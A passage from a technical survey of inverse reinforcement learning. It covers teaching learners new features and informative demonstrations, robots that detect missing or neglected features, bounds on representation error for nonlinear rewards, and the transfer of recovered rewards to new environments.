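The number of queries OVI needs grows with the logarithm of the number of candidate value functions. Viano and colleagues prove that without queries, a learner can need a number of demonstrations proportional to the number of states, even in a two-step task with only two candidates. Knowing the reward exactly isn't enough either, even with queries, because the reward shows which states are good but not which actions lead to them.

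In four simulated control tasks, Viano and colleagues trained learners with neural networks of different sizes to imitate a teacher whose network had 64 units in each layer. When the networks were the same size, methods that copied actions did well. As the learner's network shrank to as few as two units per layer, those methods did worse, while OVI still did well. A corridor learner that could tell the cells apart would benefit from such queries, since the teacher would tell it to step right. But if all the other cells look alike to the learner, it can't represent the teacher's values, so OVI's guarantee doesn't apply.

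## Choosing which features and demonstrations to teach

Neither demonstrations nor practice can lower the teaching risk, so the learner's worldview A has to change. Haug and colleagues therefore let the teacher teach new features as well as give demonstrations.

### Adding a row to the worldview

In their model, a feature is a vector f with k entries, and teaching it means adding f to A as a new row. The learner then gets one more reading, ⟨f, φ(s)⟩, in every state s. The new row could represent an extra sensor on a car, or a quantity that an instructor points out to a human learner for the first time.

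A new row can shrink the kernel but never enlarge it, so the risk can't rise. How far it falls depends on the part of f that lies in the kernel, since the learner could already see the rest. If α is the angle between that part and the hidden part of w*, then

new ρ = old ρ · sin α.

Adding the feature f reveals only the component of the hidden reward that points along the new part of f. For example, the car that detects only the right lane has a risk of 0.8. Adding a sensor that responds equally to both lanes, f = (1, 1), reduces the risk to zero, because the car can subtract its old reading from the new one to tell when it is in the middle lane.

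Haug and colleagues assume the teacher has to choose from a fixed, finite set of teachable features, since teaching f = w* would reveal the reward directly. Cost and availability limit the choice of sensors, and a human learner may understand only simple combinations of things they can observe.

### The greedy algorithm

Their algorithm, TRGREEDY, repeats three steps.

1. For each teachable feature, compute the risk that would remain if the learner had it.
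2. Teach the feature that leaves the lowest risk.
3. Demonstrate the task again, and let the learner train a policy that matches the teacher's feature expectations in its enlarged worldview.

The first step needs only linear algebra. The singular value decomposition, a standard matrix factorisation, gives k perpendicular unit vectors, each of which A either stretches by a positive factor or sends to zero. The vectors it sends to zero span the kernel, and ρ² is the sum of their squared inner products with w*. Haug and colleagues instead use the decomposition to find the one direction in the kernel that is perpendicular to every undetectable change with no effect on the reward, then take the inner product of w* with a unit vector in that direction, which gives the same result.

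If every row of A and every teachable feature picks out a single entry of φ, the greedy choice is also the best one, because ρ² is then the sum of the squared weights on the entries the learner can't observe. When features combine several entries, the greedy choice may not be the best. Suppose a driver cares equally about speed and smoothness and not at all about engine noise, so w* = (0.71, 0.71, 0), and the car starts with no features. The available features are a speed sensor, a smoothness sensor, and a sensor that reports the sum of all three. TRGREEDY picks the sum first, which lowers the risk from 1 to 0.58, and adding either of the other sensors then lowers it to 0.5. The speed and smoothness sensors together would have lowered it to zero.

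Haug and colleagues first tested TRGREEDY on a 10 × 10 grid with a few very good macrocells, a few obstacles and little reward anywhere else. In each of 100 runs, the learner started with a random five-dimensional worldview. TRGREEDY usually began by teaching it about a good macrocell or an obstacle.

They then compared three ways of choosing features on 100 random 20 × 20 grids, each with 100 macrocells and 70 randomly selected teachable features, at γ = 0.9. They scored the learner on a scale from the worst possible policy to the best.

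| Algorithm | Feature it teaches next | What the teacher must know to choose it |
|---|---|---|
| RANDOM | any | nothing |
| TRGREEDY | the one that lowers ρ most | w* and the kernel of A |
| PERFGREEDY | the one after which a simulated learner does best | w*, A, the environment and the learner's algorithm |

TRGREEDY did significantly better than RANDOM. PERFGREEDY did slightly better still, but it took far longer, because it has to simulate a full round of learning for every feature it hasn't yet taught. The learner would end up with the same worldview under all three methods if it were taught all 70 features, so the comparison measures how quickly the learner improves.

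The lane example shows how each greedy method can go wrong. Suppose a car with no features can be given one sensor, which detects either the middle lane or any lane. TRGREEDY chooses the second, because its risk is 0.14, compared with 0.6 for the first. But a car with that sensor can match the driver and still lose 1.8, while a car that detects the middle lane loses nothing. PERFGREEDY may not do better, because its simulated car might happen to move to the middle lane while the real one, which can't tell the lanes apart, stays on the right. As Haug and colleagues point out, a teacher who doesn't know the learner's exact algorithm has no guarantee that the real learner will do as well as the simulated one.

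TRGREEDY still needs a teacher who knows both w* and what the learner can't see. Abbeel and Ng turned to demonstrations because they couldn't specify the values of w*, so TRGREEDY wouldn't help in their setting. The assumption makes more sense when the reward is already written down and the learner is a person. Haug and colleagues hope for systems that would store an expert's knowledge as a reward function and teach it to people.

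### Demonstrations for a learner with the right features

When the teacher and learner use the same features, the teacher only has to choose demonstrations. Brown and Niekum look for the smallest set that teaches the task. These demonstrations only have to reveal the boundaries of the cone of weights that explain the teacher's whole policy, because the learner doesn't have to recover w*.

In one example, the teacher walks to the top left corner of a grid with one grey cell and five white ones. One route shows only that grey is no better than white, so a learner could still think they are equal. A route that starts in the top right corner and detours around the grey cell reveals as much about the weights as the teacher's entire policy.

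Their algorithm, Set Cover Optimal Teaching (SCOT), finds such routes automatically. It computes the teacher's policy and the inequalities it implies, then uses linear programming to discard the redundant ones. Next, it generates possible demonstrations from each starting state and repeatedly picks the one that reveals the most uncovered inequalities, until it has covered them all. Brown and Niekum call it a (1 − 1/e)-approximation. For greedy covering, this normally means that if the smallest sufficient set contains n demonstrations, the algorithm's first n cover at least 63 per cent of the inequalities.

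An earlier method by Cakmak and Lopes picks the demonstrations that most reduce the volume of the cone, which it estimates by sampling random points. This often makes it stop too early. For example, if the teacher shows two equally good actions in the same state, the weights must satisfy an equation. The weights that satisfy it form a flat slice with no volume, but the slice can still contain very different rewards. Brown and Niekum compared the methods on 20 random 9 × 9 grids with eight features, where each demonstration was one action in one state.

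| Method | Demonstrations | Loss in true reward | States with a wrong action | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volume, 100,000 points | 5.2 | 1.539 | 31.4% | 568 s |
| Volume, 1 million points | 6.7 | 1.076 | 19.6% | 1,621 s |
| Volume, 10 million points | 8.5 | 0.555 | 18.6% | 10,291 s |
| SCOT | 17.2 | 0.001 | 0.7% | 1 s |

So about 17 well-chosen actions were enough to teach a task with 81 states. This gives a benchmark for learners that choose their own questions. On 100 random 10 × 10 grids, a learner that asked about the state where its best guess risked the largest loss came close to SCOT. A learner that asked about the state where it was most unsure of the action finished no better than one that asked at random.

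A learner can also infer more from a demonstration if it knows that the teacher chose the demonstration to be informative. In a row of cells with black, orange and white features, a short demonstration may be consistent with a strong preference for black. But a good teacher with this preference would have started at the far left and walked to the black cell at the right, so the short demonstration is evidence against that preference. Brown and Niekum's BIO-IRL algorithm makes this inference by comparing the demonstrations with the ones SCOT would have chosen for each candidate reward. In a simulated task of sorting balls into bins, it learned from fewer demonstrations than the standard Bayesian method. BIO-IRL assumes that the teacher chose the demonstrations to be informative, so a person who was simply doing the task would mislead it.

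### Teachers who watch the learner

SCOT chooses all its demonstrations in advance. A driving instructor would normally watch the student and then work on whatever was going badly. Kamalaruban, Devidze and colleagues (2019), in *Interactive Teaching Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study this kind of teaching for a maximum-entropy learner that updates its weights ŵ after each demonstration:

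ŵ ← ŵ − η(μ(learner) − μ(demonstration)).

Here η is the size of the step, and the learner computes its own feature expectations from the state in which the demonstration started.

Their omniscient teacher knows ŵ and η, and picks the demonstration that will move ŵ closest to a target. Under some conditions, the number of demonstrations needed to bring the learner within ε of the teacher grows only as log(1/ε), so halving ε adds a fixed number of demonstrations. The bounds for randomly sampled demonstrations grow as 1/ε². One of the conditions is that the teacher can always find a demonstration that moves ŵ almost directly toward the target. The permitted deviation scales as ε⁴, so halving ε divides it by 16.

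The black-box teacher doesn't know how the learner works. It tests the learner every few rounds, and until the next test it demonstrates the task in which the learner's reward, measured by the true reward function, differs most from the teacher's own. Kamalaruban and colleagues compared both teachers with one that chose demonstrations at random, using a driving simulator with 40 stretches of road of eight types. The learner already knew how to avoid cars and stones, and had to learn about grass, pedestrians and lanes reserved for cars with passengers.

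The learner learned much faster with either teacher than with random choice. On the reserved lanes, the black-box teacher did even better than the omniscient one, because it chose the tasks where the learner was losing the most reward, while the omniscient teacher chose demonstrations to bring the learner's weights closer to the target weights.

This strategy fails if the learner can't learn the task at all. In another experiment, the teacher preferred the reserved lane unless police were present, a preference the learner's linear reward couldn't express. The black-box teacher kept demonstrating that task even though the learner made no progress, and the learner did worse overall than with random demonstrations.

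A teacher may also have to account for a learner that avoids certain cells, as on Tschiatschek and colleagues' grid of stars and pluses. Their learner-aware teacher chooses the demonstrations from which the learner will earn the highest true reward, even if those demonstrations show a worse policy. Tschiatschek and colleagues tested it on 10 × 10 grids that also contained dots worth 0.2, with learners that balanced matching the demonstrations against avoiding some cells. The table gives the average reward on ten grids.

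| Kinds of cell the learner avoids | Teacher ignores this | Teacher allows for this |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.99 | 8.00 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 7.20 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 4.86 |
| 5 | 0.01 | 3.15 |
| 6 | 0.00 | 1.30 |

The second learner avoids the area around the stars. The ordinary teacher keeps demonstrating how to reach the stars, so the learner earns almost no reward and never finds out that the pluses are nearly as good.

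A teacher who doesn't know the learner's preferences can discover them by trial and error. After each round, the teacher observes the feature expectations that the learner achieved. In one of Tschiatschek and colleagues' algorithms, the teacher uses them to rule out behaviour that the learner won't adopt, then demonstrates the best remaining policy. In another, the teacher demonstrates something slightly better than what the learner just did. Both algorithms quickly came close to the results of a teacher who knew the preferences from the start. The teacher still has to know w* to decide what counts as better.

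### Learners that notice a gap

A person training a household robot usually doesn't know the numerical values of w* or what the robot's features leave out, so the robot has to detect missing features itself. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) uses a common model of imperfect teachers, in which the probability of a demonstration is proportional to exp(β × its reward). At β = 0 the person acts at random, and at high β the person acts nearly optimally.

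Most methods fix β in advance. Bobu and colleagues' robot estimates it together with the weights. They fix the length of the weight vector at 1, because doubling the weights would have the same effect as doubling β. If the demonstration can only be explained with a low β, whichever weights are used, the person seems to be acting at random whatever the goal. The robot then treats its features as unable to explain the demonstration, and can either stop and ask for help or ignore the input and carry on.

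In a test of this, 12 people guided a robot arm as it carried a cup of coffee from a shelf to a table, past a laptop. The robot's reward function had three features: efficiency, distance from the table and distance from the laptop.

- When the researchers asked people to avoid the laptop, ten of the 12 demonstrations gave the right weights with high confidence.
- When they asked people to keep the cup away from their own bodies, a feature the robot didn't have, its confidence was low for all weights.
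- When people gave the same lesson from a different starting position, some of their routes also happened to avoid the laptop. From one of these, the robot concluded with high confidence that the laptop was what mattered.
- When they asked people to keep the cup close to the table, most lowered it gradually, although the best score came from lowering it at once. A single demonstration therefore looked poorly explained, even though the robot had the right feature.

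The third result is the most worrying because the robot mistook a lesson about an unknown feature for one about a known feature, and detected no problem. Pooling all 12 demonstrations lowered the robot's confidence, since other people had ignored the laptop. In the fourth case, pooling let the robot find the right feature. More varied demonstrations therefore help with both errors. But Bobu and colleagues warn that a robot with more features can explain more behavior by accident, so it needs more evidence to tell a missing feature from ordinary human error.

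They also tested the idea with 12 people who pushed the arm to correct it as it moved. When the robot lacked the relevant feature, discounting corrections that it couldn't explain left it significantly closer to the intended behaviour than learning from every push. Discounting kept the robot from learning the wrong thing from those corrections, but didn't teach it what the person wanted. When the robot had the feature, the two methods did equally well.

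In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning*, Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2021) have the robot ask the person to teach it a new feature when it can't explain a correction. The person does this through feature traces, moving the arm from a place where the feature is strong to one where it is weak, for example from directly above the laptop to a comfortable distance away. The robot then trains a small neural network to give each state a value between 0 and 1 that decreases along every trace. It adds this feature to its list with a weight of zero, then uses the original correction to learn the weight.

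Traces are an efficient way to teach because every pair of states in a trace gives a comparison. Ten traces of 21 states each give 2,100 comparisons, and treating all the starting points as equal and all the end points as equal adds another 90. In tests on a real robot arm and in a simulated user study, rewards learned with traces generalised better than those a neural network learned from full demonstrations, and people had to provide less input.

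In the worldview, the person has added a row to A without knowing what A was. But the robot must already record the information that the feature depends on. In these experiments it had the positions of its joints and of nearby objects, so it could compute its distance from a laptop, but no trace could have taught it about the temperature of the coffee. Accidental correlations between positions and orientations also made it hard for the robot to learn from both together, so the researchers gave it only one or the other, which meant that someone had to know roughly what information the feature depended on.

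### Asking about neglected features

A robot can have the right feature and still learn nothing about it if people neglect that feature in their demonstrations. Someone concentrating on keeping a cup upright may carry it past a laptop at many different distances. From these demonstrations alone, the robot can't tell whether the person doesn't care about the distance to the laptop or was busy with the cup.

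*Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) uses variation between demonstrations to detect features that people neglect. A feature should vary more when people neglect it than when they control it carefully. To judge how much variation suggests neglect, the researchers simulate demonstrators who do and don't attend to each feature. The robot finds the set of neglected features that best fits the variation it observes, and tells the person, for example, that it is uncertain how to handle the distance to the laptop. After the person gives new demonstrations with that in mind, the robot relies mainly on the new ones for the laptop and on the old ones for everything else.

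In simulation, the robot started with ten demonstrations that neglected one or two of four features, and then received up to five more. It generally recovered the reward faster than when it asked about features at random, and came close to a version that was given the neglected features. The gain was smallest for height above the table, where attending to the other three features already gave good results. When the researchers added four irrelevant objects, such as an apple and a fork, a language model first removed the features it rated unimportant.

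In a study with a real robot arm, 12 people gave new demonstrations under three conditions. The table shows the average change in the true reward, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| What the robot did before asking | Change in reward |
|---|---|
| Gave no guidance | −0.018 |
| Showed its current behaviour | −0.016 |
| Named the neglected feature | +0.021 |

The improvement depended on how the robot weighted the demonstrations. When it gave the old and new ones equal weight, naming the feature led to a change of −0.017, no better than the other conditions. When it used the special weighting in all three conditions, the differences between them were no longer statistically significant. Merker and colleagues argue that only the explanation justifies this weighting, because without it the robot has no information about what people were attending to. That is reasonable, but it means the study is better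 evidence that knowing what a demonstration is about helps the robot than that explanations make people better demonstrators. The robot also always named the right feature, so the study didn't test whether it could find neglected features in human demonstrations.

### Features that nobody thinks of

TRGREEDY can teach only the features on its list, and Merker and colleagues' robot can ask only about features it already has. Their language model could also remove an important feature by mistake. Feature traces work without a list, but only if a person notices the problem and knows what they were trying to correct. Interactive teachers can discover what a learner does badly without knowing its worldview, but they judge the learner by a reward that already includes everything that matters.

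Low confidence is the only one of these signals that can appear before anyone has named the missing feature, but it can fail to appear even when the teacher is perfect. For example, the car that detects only the right lane can explain the driver's move to the middle lane by a penalty for the right one. That penalty makes the hard shoulder score as well as the middle lane, so the predicted probability of choosing the middle lane is one half at high β and one third at β = 0. Ten such demonstrations are therefore about 58 times as likely under high β as under β = 0, and the car's confidence in a misleading reward grows with more demonstrations.

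Closing the right lane wouldn't change the car's estimate of β either, because the two remaining choices look equally good to the car and it gives each a probability of one half at every value of β. With those probabilities, ten moves in a row to the middle lane would have only a 1 in 1,024 chance. If the car records which way the driver steers, it could detect the missing feature by checking how often people choose each of the options it considers equal.

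## When the true reward is not a weighted sum of the features

A weighted sum of features may be unable to express the teacher's reward even if it includes every feature the teacher cares about, because the value of one feature may depend on another. The feature-matching guarantee relies on R(π) = ⟨w*, μ(π)⟩, which holds only for linear rewards. The guarantee weakens as the true reward gets further from linear.

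### Representation error

Syed and Schapire measure this distance by the representation error,

ε_R = min over w of max over s of |R(s) − ⟨w, φ(s)⟩|.

This is the largest error that the best weighted sum makes in any state. The minimum is over only the weights that the learner's algorithm allows, such as those of length at most 1.

Suppose the learner matches the teacher's feature expectations to within ε. Let w be the best-fitting weights, and let e(s) = R(s) − ⟨w, φ(s)⟩ be the part of the reward they miss, so that |e(s)| ≤ ε_R in every state. Adding up the rewards along a trajectory gives

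R(π) = ⟨w, μ(π)⟩ + E[ Σₜ γᵗ e(sₜ) ].

Since 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ), the last term lies between −ε_R/(1 − γ) and ε_R/(1 − γ). In the worst case it is at the top of this range for the teacher and at the bottom for the learner. The other terms, ⟨w, μ(π_T)⟩ and ⟨w, μ(π_L)⟩, differ by at most ε, as before. Therefore

|R(π_T) − R(π_L)| ≤ ε + 2ε_R/(1 − γ).

More demonstrations reduce ε but leave the second term unchanged. Allowing weights longer than 1 may reduce ε_R, but then their length multiplies ε.

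Abbeel and Ng remarked briefly that, in this case, their algorithm shows a "graceful degradation of performance", with an additional loss of order ε_R. That is correct for a fixed γ, because 1/(1 − γ) is then a constant, which order notation omits. Syed and Schapire's theorem includes the factor explicitly, and it can be large. An error of 0.01 in the reward can add 0.2 to the loss at γ = 0.9, 2 at γ = 0.99 and 20 at γ = 0.999.

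Whether this is graceful depends on whether the loss is measured relative to the largest possible total reward or in absolute terms. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, that total is 1/(1 − γ), and the loss is 2 per cent of it in all three cases. But keeping the loss below a fixed number requires more accurate features as the horizon gets longer.

Representation error also increases the number of demonstrations the learner needs. In Syed and Schapire's theorem, that number depends on the tolerance ε minus 2ε_R/(1 − γ). With ten features, γ = 0.9 and ε = 1, the learner needs about 11,000 trajectories if the features represent the reward exactly. An ε_R of 0.025 halves the tolerance and raises the number to about 43,000. At 0.04 the number is about 270,000, and at 0.05 no tolerance remains, so the theorem doesn't apply for any number of trajectories.

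### Two features that are valuable only together

Suppose a robot supplies a workbench. The feature f₁ is 1 if there is a bolt on the bench, and f₂ is 1 if there is a nut. Neither part is useful alone, so the reward is R = f₁f₂. At every step, the robot opens one of two boxes and puts its contents on the empty bench. The paired box contains either both parts or nothing, with equal probability. The single box contains either a bolt or a nut, also with equal probability.

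The best linear fit, allowing a constant, is ½f₁ + ½f₂ − ¼.

| Bolt | Nut | True reward | Best linear fit | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.25 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | −0.25 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.25 | −0.25 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 |

No other weights do better. For any weighted sum plus a constant, the values in the first and last rows add up to the same total as the values in the two middle rows. For the true reward, those totals are 1 and 0. The four errors have to account for this difference of 1, so at least one of them must be 1/4 or more. Hence ε_R = 1/4. (Including a constant is harmless, because it adds the same amount to every policy's total.)

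A teacher who always opens the paired box earns 0.5 per step on average, or 5 in total at γ = 0.9. A learner that always opens the single box earns nothing. Both have a bolt half the time and a nut half the time, so the learner matches the teacher's feature expectations of (5, 5) exactly but earns 5 less. The bound is 0 + 2 × 0.25/0.1 = 5, which equals this loss, so no tighter bound is possible without further assumptions.

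Every policy at this workbench has the same feature expectations, so μ(Π) is a single point with diameter zero. If the reward were linear, no learner could lose anything. Here the reward is not linear, and a maximum-entropy learner, which would open the two boxes equally often, would lose 2.5. A learner that copied the teacher's choice of box would lose nothing. The recordings contain the information needed to choose correctly, since the teacher's nuts and bolts always arrive together, but averaging each feature separately discards it.

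### The condition from utility theory

Decision theorists studied the same problem long before inverse reinforcement learning existed. They wanted to know when a person's preferences over outcomes with several attributes, such as health and wealth, can be represented as a sum of separate scores, one for each attribute. The required condition is called additive independence, and it holds when the person cares how likely each level of each attribute is, but not which levels occur together.

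For two attributes, the course slides *Multiattribute Utility Theory* state the condition as indifference between two lotteries. The first gives (x₁, x₂) or (x₁′, x₂′) with equal chance, and the second gives (x₁, x₂′) or (x₁′, x₂) with equal chance. If x means a part is present and x′ means it is absent, the first lottery is the paired box and the second is the single box.

In 1965 Fishburn proved, in *Independence in Utility Theory with Whole Product Sets*, that indifference between suitable pairs of gambles implies a utility function of the form

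u(x₁, …, xₙ) = u₁(x₁) + … + uₙ(xₙ).

The theorem requires every combination of attribute levels to be a possible outcome and u to be a von Neumann–Morgenstern utility function, meaning that the person ranks gambles by their expected utility. It doesn't require u to be continuous, and the attributes can be of any kind. Bacchus and Grove (1995), in *Graphical models for preference and utility*, state that the utility function is a sum of this kind if and only if the person is indifferent between any two probability distributions that give each attribute the same distribution when it is taken separately. For background, they cite Keeney and Raiffa's 1976 book on decisions with multiple objectives.

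With two attributes the proof takes one line. Indifference between the lotteries means that u(x₁, x₂) + u(x₁′, x₂′) = u(x₁, x₂′) + u(x₁′, x₂). Holding x₁′ and x₂′ fixed as reference levels and rearranging gives

u(x₁, x₂) = u(x₁, x₂′) + [u(x₁′, x₂) − u(x₁′, x₂′)].

The first term depends only on x₁ and the bracket only on x₂.

An interaction between features prevents a weighted sum from matching the reward only if the agent can encounter the combinations that reveal the interaction, which is why every combination must be possible. If a nut never arrived without a bolt, a weight of 1 on nuts and 0 on bolts would reproduce the workbench reward exactly.

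The same equation also gives a lower bound on the representation error. If its two sides differ by D, the argument from the workbench table gives ε_R ≥ |D|/4. Bacchus and Grove describe a person whose utility is 5 when healthy and wealthy, 2 when only healthy, 1 when only wealthy, and 0 when neither. Here D = 5 + 0 − 2 − 1 = 2, so every weighted sum is wrong by at least 0.5 in at least one of the four cases. This person values an equal chance of both or neither at 2.5 and an equal chance of health alone or wealth alone at 1.5, but any weighted sum would value the two gambles equally.

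This person always prefers to be healthy, whether rich or poor, and always prefers to be rich, whether healthy or ill. Bacchus and Grove call this weaker property utility independence. *Conditional Utility, Utility Independence, and Utility Networks* (2013) describes it as qualitative, because it only involves comparing utilities, whereas additive independence is arithmetic. The signs that Syed and Schapire's game relies on are qualitative in the same way. Even if someone knows for certain that more of every feature is better, the reward may not be a weighted sum of the features.

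Even with additive independence, a single weight may not be enough to represent preferences over a numerical feature such as speed. The theorem allows each uᵢ to have any shape, but a single weight makes it a straight line. A driver who prefers 50 km/h to both 30 and 90 may have additive preferences, but no weight on speed can express them. Giving each band of speeds its own feature solves this problem but doesn't capture interactions between speed and other features.

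### Adding features until the reward is linear

Whether a reward is linear depends on the choice of features. In the workbench example, adding f₁f₂ as a third feature makes the true weights (0, 0, 1) and reduces ε_R to zero. In Haug and colleagues' terms, the original learner lacked one of the teacher's features. The paired box now has feature expectations (5, 5, 5) and the single box (5, 5, 0), so a learner has to open the paired box to match the teacher.

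This works for any reward on finitely many states. With n binary features, there are 2ⁿ combinations of values and 2ⁿ products, counting the constant, and a weighted sum of these products can reproduce any reward. Using one feature per state also works. Kusaka, Kudo and colleagues (2026) remark in *Reward-Estimated Hypergradient for Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Black-Box Follower* that features of this kind make a wrong choice of features harmless in discrete environments.

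The number of demonstrations and the amount of computation needed depend on which features the designer adds. Twenty binary features have 1,048,576 products. Syed and Schapire's bound on the number of demonstrations grows only with the logarithm of the number of features, so at γ = 0.9 and ε = 1 the bound rises from about 12,000 trajectories for the original twenty features to about 32,000 for all the products. Computation is a bigger obstacle, because each additional binary feature doubles the number of weights and feature totals to compute.

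That sample bound also assumes that the weights add up to 1. The reward f₁f₂ meets this assumption when the products are features, because it needs a weight of 1 on one product and 0 on the rest. With one feature per state, the same reward needs a weight of 1 on each of the 262,144 states in which both parts are present. Small errors in the estimated frequencies of those states can add up to a large error in the total reward.

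Using one feature per state also defeats the purpose of features. The feature expectations become the discounted frequency of each state, so the learner has to match how often the teacher is in every state. The weight learned for one state also no longer applies to others. A weight on being close to a pedestrian applies on every street, including streets the teacher never drove down. But if each state has its own weight, the only evidence about an unvisited state is that the teacher didn't go there, which is uninformative if the teacher couldn't have reached it.

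A designer can instead add only the products that matter. *On the decomposition of Generalized Additive Independence models* (2016) describes the corresponding utility model, in which each term depends on a small group of attributes and the groups may overlap. For example, a restaurant customer's preferences over types of wine and main courses need a term that depends on both. The model again requires indifference, here between distributions that agree on how often each combination occurs within each group. A feature-matching learner would have to match those frequencies but could ignore combinations across groups.

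Bacchus and Grove show that a graph can represent the groups, with a point for each attribute and a line between any two that interact. They prove that every utility function has a graph that represents these independences exactly, and that one can read the function's general form from the graph. If 20 binary features form a chain in which each interacts only with its neighbours, the reward needs 40 numbers (a constant, 20 weights on single features and 19 on products of neighbours) instead of about a million.

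Someone still has to identify which features interact. Bacchus and Grove think people are generally good at judging whether one attribute is relevant to their preferences about another. But their claim is about utility independence, which holds for the person who values health and wealth even though those two features interact. Asking people whether they would always want more of a feature will therefore miss some interactions, and it would be better to ask them to choose between a paired box and a single box.

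### Learning a nonlinear reward

In practice, a designer can let the learner find the interactions by giving it a more flexible reward function. This could be a neural network that takes φ(s) as its input. Kamalaruban and colleagues tried a simpler form in their driving simulator, where the teacher liked the reserved lane except when police were present:

R(s) = ⟨a, φ(s)⟩ + ⟨b, φ(s)⟩².

Squaring a weighted sum creates products of features. Let h be 1 in the reserved lane and p be 1 when police are present, and suppose the lane is worth 1 without police and −5 with them. Then −2h − 3p + 3(h − p)² gives both values, and is 0 when there are police but no reserved lane. With the squared term, the learner succeeded at the task it had failed with a linear reward, and it learned considerably faster from the black-box teacher than from random demonstrations.

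The performance bound extends to nonlinear rewards. Its derivation used linearity only to show that two policies with similar feature expectations earn similar total rewards under every reward function the learner considers possible. If the learner uses another set of candidate reward functions, not necessarily linear, and finds a policy whose total reward is within ε of the teacher's under every candidate, the two policies' totals under the true reward still differ by at most ε + 2ε_R/(1 − γ). Here ε_R is the largest error, over states, of the candidate closest to the true reward.

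If the set of candidate rewards is finite, each candidate can serve as a feature, as in Joshi and colleagues' work on correct answers, and the number of demonstrations needed grows with the logarithm of the number of candidates. A larger set can reduce ε_R, but it makes agreement harder. If the set contains every reward between 0 and 1, ε_R = 0 for any true reward in that range, and the learner must again copy the demonstrator's state frequencies.

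However, ordinary training may not achieve this agreement. Kamalaruban and colleagues' learner matches feature totals only when its reward is linear. With a nonlinear reward, it compares totals of the reward's gradient, which measures how much the reward in each state would change if each parameter changed slightly. This gradient depends on the current parameters, so the learner's and demonstrator's totals can match without their policies agreeing under other candidate rewards.

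With the squared reward, training can fail if b starts at zero. The gradient with respect to b is 2⟨b, φ(s)⟩φ(s), which is then zero in every state, so b never changes. At the workbench, this learner would keep treating the two boxes as equally good, however often it saw the teacher open the paired one. Starting with a small positive weight on both parts would solve this particular problem, because the gradient would then include f₁f₂, which has a higher total for the teacher.

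Kamalaruban and colleagues do prove a guarantee for nonlinear rewards that change smoothly with their parameters. It requires some setting of the parameters at which the learner's policy earns within ε/2 of the teacher's total. The teacher also has to know that setting and be able to steer the learner towards it. If the learner's parameters end up at distance d from the target, the resulting difference in true reward is at most

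R_max · √(8md/(1 − γ)⁵),

where R_max is the largest absolute reward in any state and m limits how fast the learner's reward changes with its parameters. For R_max = m = 1 and γ = 0.9, keeping this bound below 1 requires d to be at most about one millionth. A real learner may do well with far less accurate parameters, but the theorem doesn't promise it.

### Experiments with the wrong features

Kusaka and colleagues tested what happens when a learner infers a reward using the wrong features. Their learner sets the insulation and airflow in a simulated building with eight zones. A second agent, the teacher, controls the heating and cooling. The learner watches the teacher, infers its reward, and uses that reward to predict how the teacher will respond to changes in the building.

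The second agent's reward normally penalises the square of each zone's temperature deviation, plus the effort of heating and cooling. The learner's own objective is to keep temperatures uniform at a low cost. The table gives the learner's average return on that objective, where closer to zero is better.

| What the learner assumes about the other agent's reward | Learner's return |
|---|---|
| Correct features | −129.6 |
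| Squares only, when the true reward also has cross terms | −128.4 to −129.5 |
| Three largest temperature weights frozen at their true values | −141.4 |
| Three other weights frozen at wrong values | −129.9 |
| Two irrelevant cross terms added | −131.8 |
| Five irrelevant cross terms added | −130.9 |
| Nothing: it ignores how the other agent will respond | −153.2 |

A cross term is the product of the temperature deviations in two zones, so the second row is a version of the workbench problem. Leaving these terms out did no visible harm. One could not have predicted this from the worst-case bound, because ε_R is infinite. Temperature deviations in the model have no upper limit, and no weighted sum of squares stays within a fixed distance of a product. But the derivation of the bound needs only the average error over the states that the teacher and learner visit. Large deviations should be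 rare in a building with working temperature control, so the missing products should usually be small.

The three largest weights made up about 80 per cent of the total weight on temperature. Freezing them at their correct values lowered the learner's return by about 12, although it introduced no error. Freezing them at the wrong values (1, 1 and 1 instead of 8, 3 and 8) had almost no effect. Kusaka and colleagues explain that the demonstrations contained little information about those three features, and that their algorithm already suppresses directions in which the data are weak.

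That suppression also makes the scores hard to interpret. In the test with cross terms, a learner that knew the other agent's reward exactly scored between −155.8 and −171.4, worse than the learner with the wrong features. Its calculations became unstable because the true reward was very steep, while the inferred reward was smoother. A higher return in this experiment therefore doesn't mean the learner recovered the reward more accurately. The samples were also small, and the paper reports five runs with the wrong features in one place and three in another.

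The experiment shows that a learner can sometimes predict another agent well enough for its own purposes without the right features. It doesn't measure the performance gap, because the learner never takes over the heating and nobody evaluates it using the other agent's reward. Kusaka and colleagues assume a linear reward with known features in their theory and leave the extension to nonlinear rewards for future work.

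## Using a recovered reward in a new environment

Feature matching gives the learner a policy for the teacher's environment but nothing it can use to plan in other environments. Suppose the driver moves to the middle lane at once, so that μ_E = (1, 9), and the learner then has to use a road where that lane is closed. The learner can only reach feature expectations between (1, 0), on the hard shoulder, and (10, 0), in the right lane. The nearest of these to (1, 9) is (1, 0), so it parks on the shoulder and earns 0.6 instead of the 6.0 it would earn in the right lane. The margin heuristic's learner did the same when roadworks closed the lane.

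The opposite change does less harm. If the driver demonstrates on the road with the closed lane and the learner later drives on an open one, matching the driver's totals of (10, 0) still earns 6.0, because R(π) = ⟨w*, μ(π)⟩ holds in every environment. But the best policy on the open road earns 7.8, so the driver's old totals are a poor standard there.

A learner that knew w* could plan well on both roads, which is the main reason to want the reward itself. Cao and colleagues connect this to the economist Robert Lucas's 1976 argument that people's decision rules change when government policy changes, so a model fitted to their old behaviour can't predict the effects of a new policy.

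In *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024) call a recovered reward r̂ ε-transferable to a set of environments if, in every one of them, the optimal policy for r̂ is within ε of optimal under the true reward. The environments share their states, actions and true reward but differ in their transition probabilities.

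### What a random teacher reveals

Most of the theory of transfer assumes an entropy-regularised teacher, who maximises the expected discounted sum of

r(s, a) + λ · (entropy of the teacher's choice in s).

This teacher takes better actions more often, with probability π(a|s) = exp((Q(s, a) − V(s))/λ). The maximum-entropy learner does the same with λ = 1. As λ approaches 0, the teacher approaches an ordinary optimal one.

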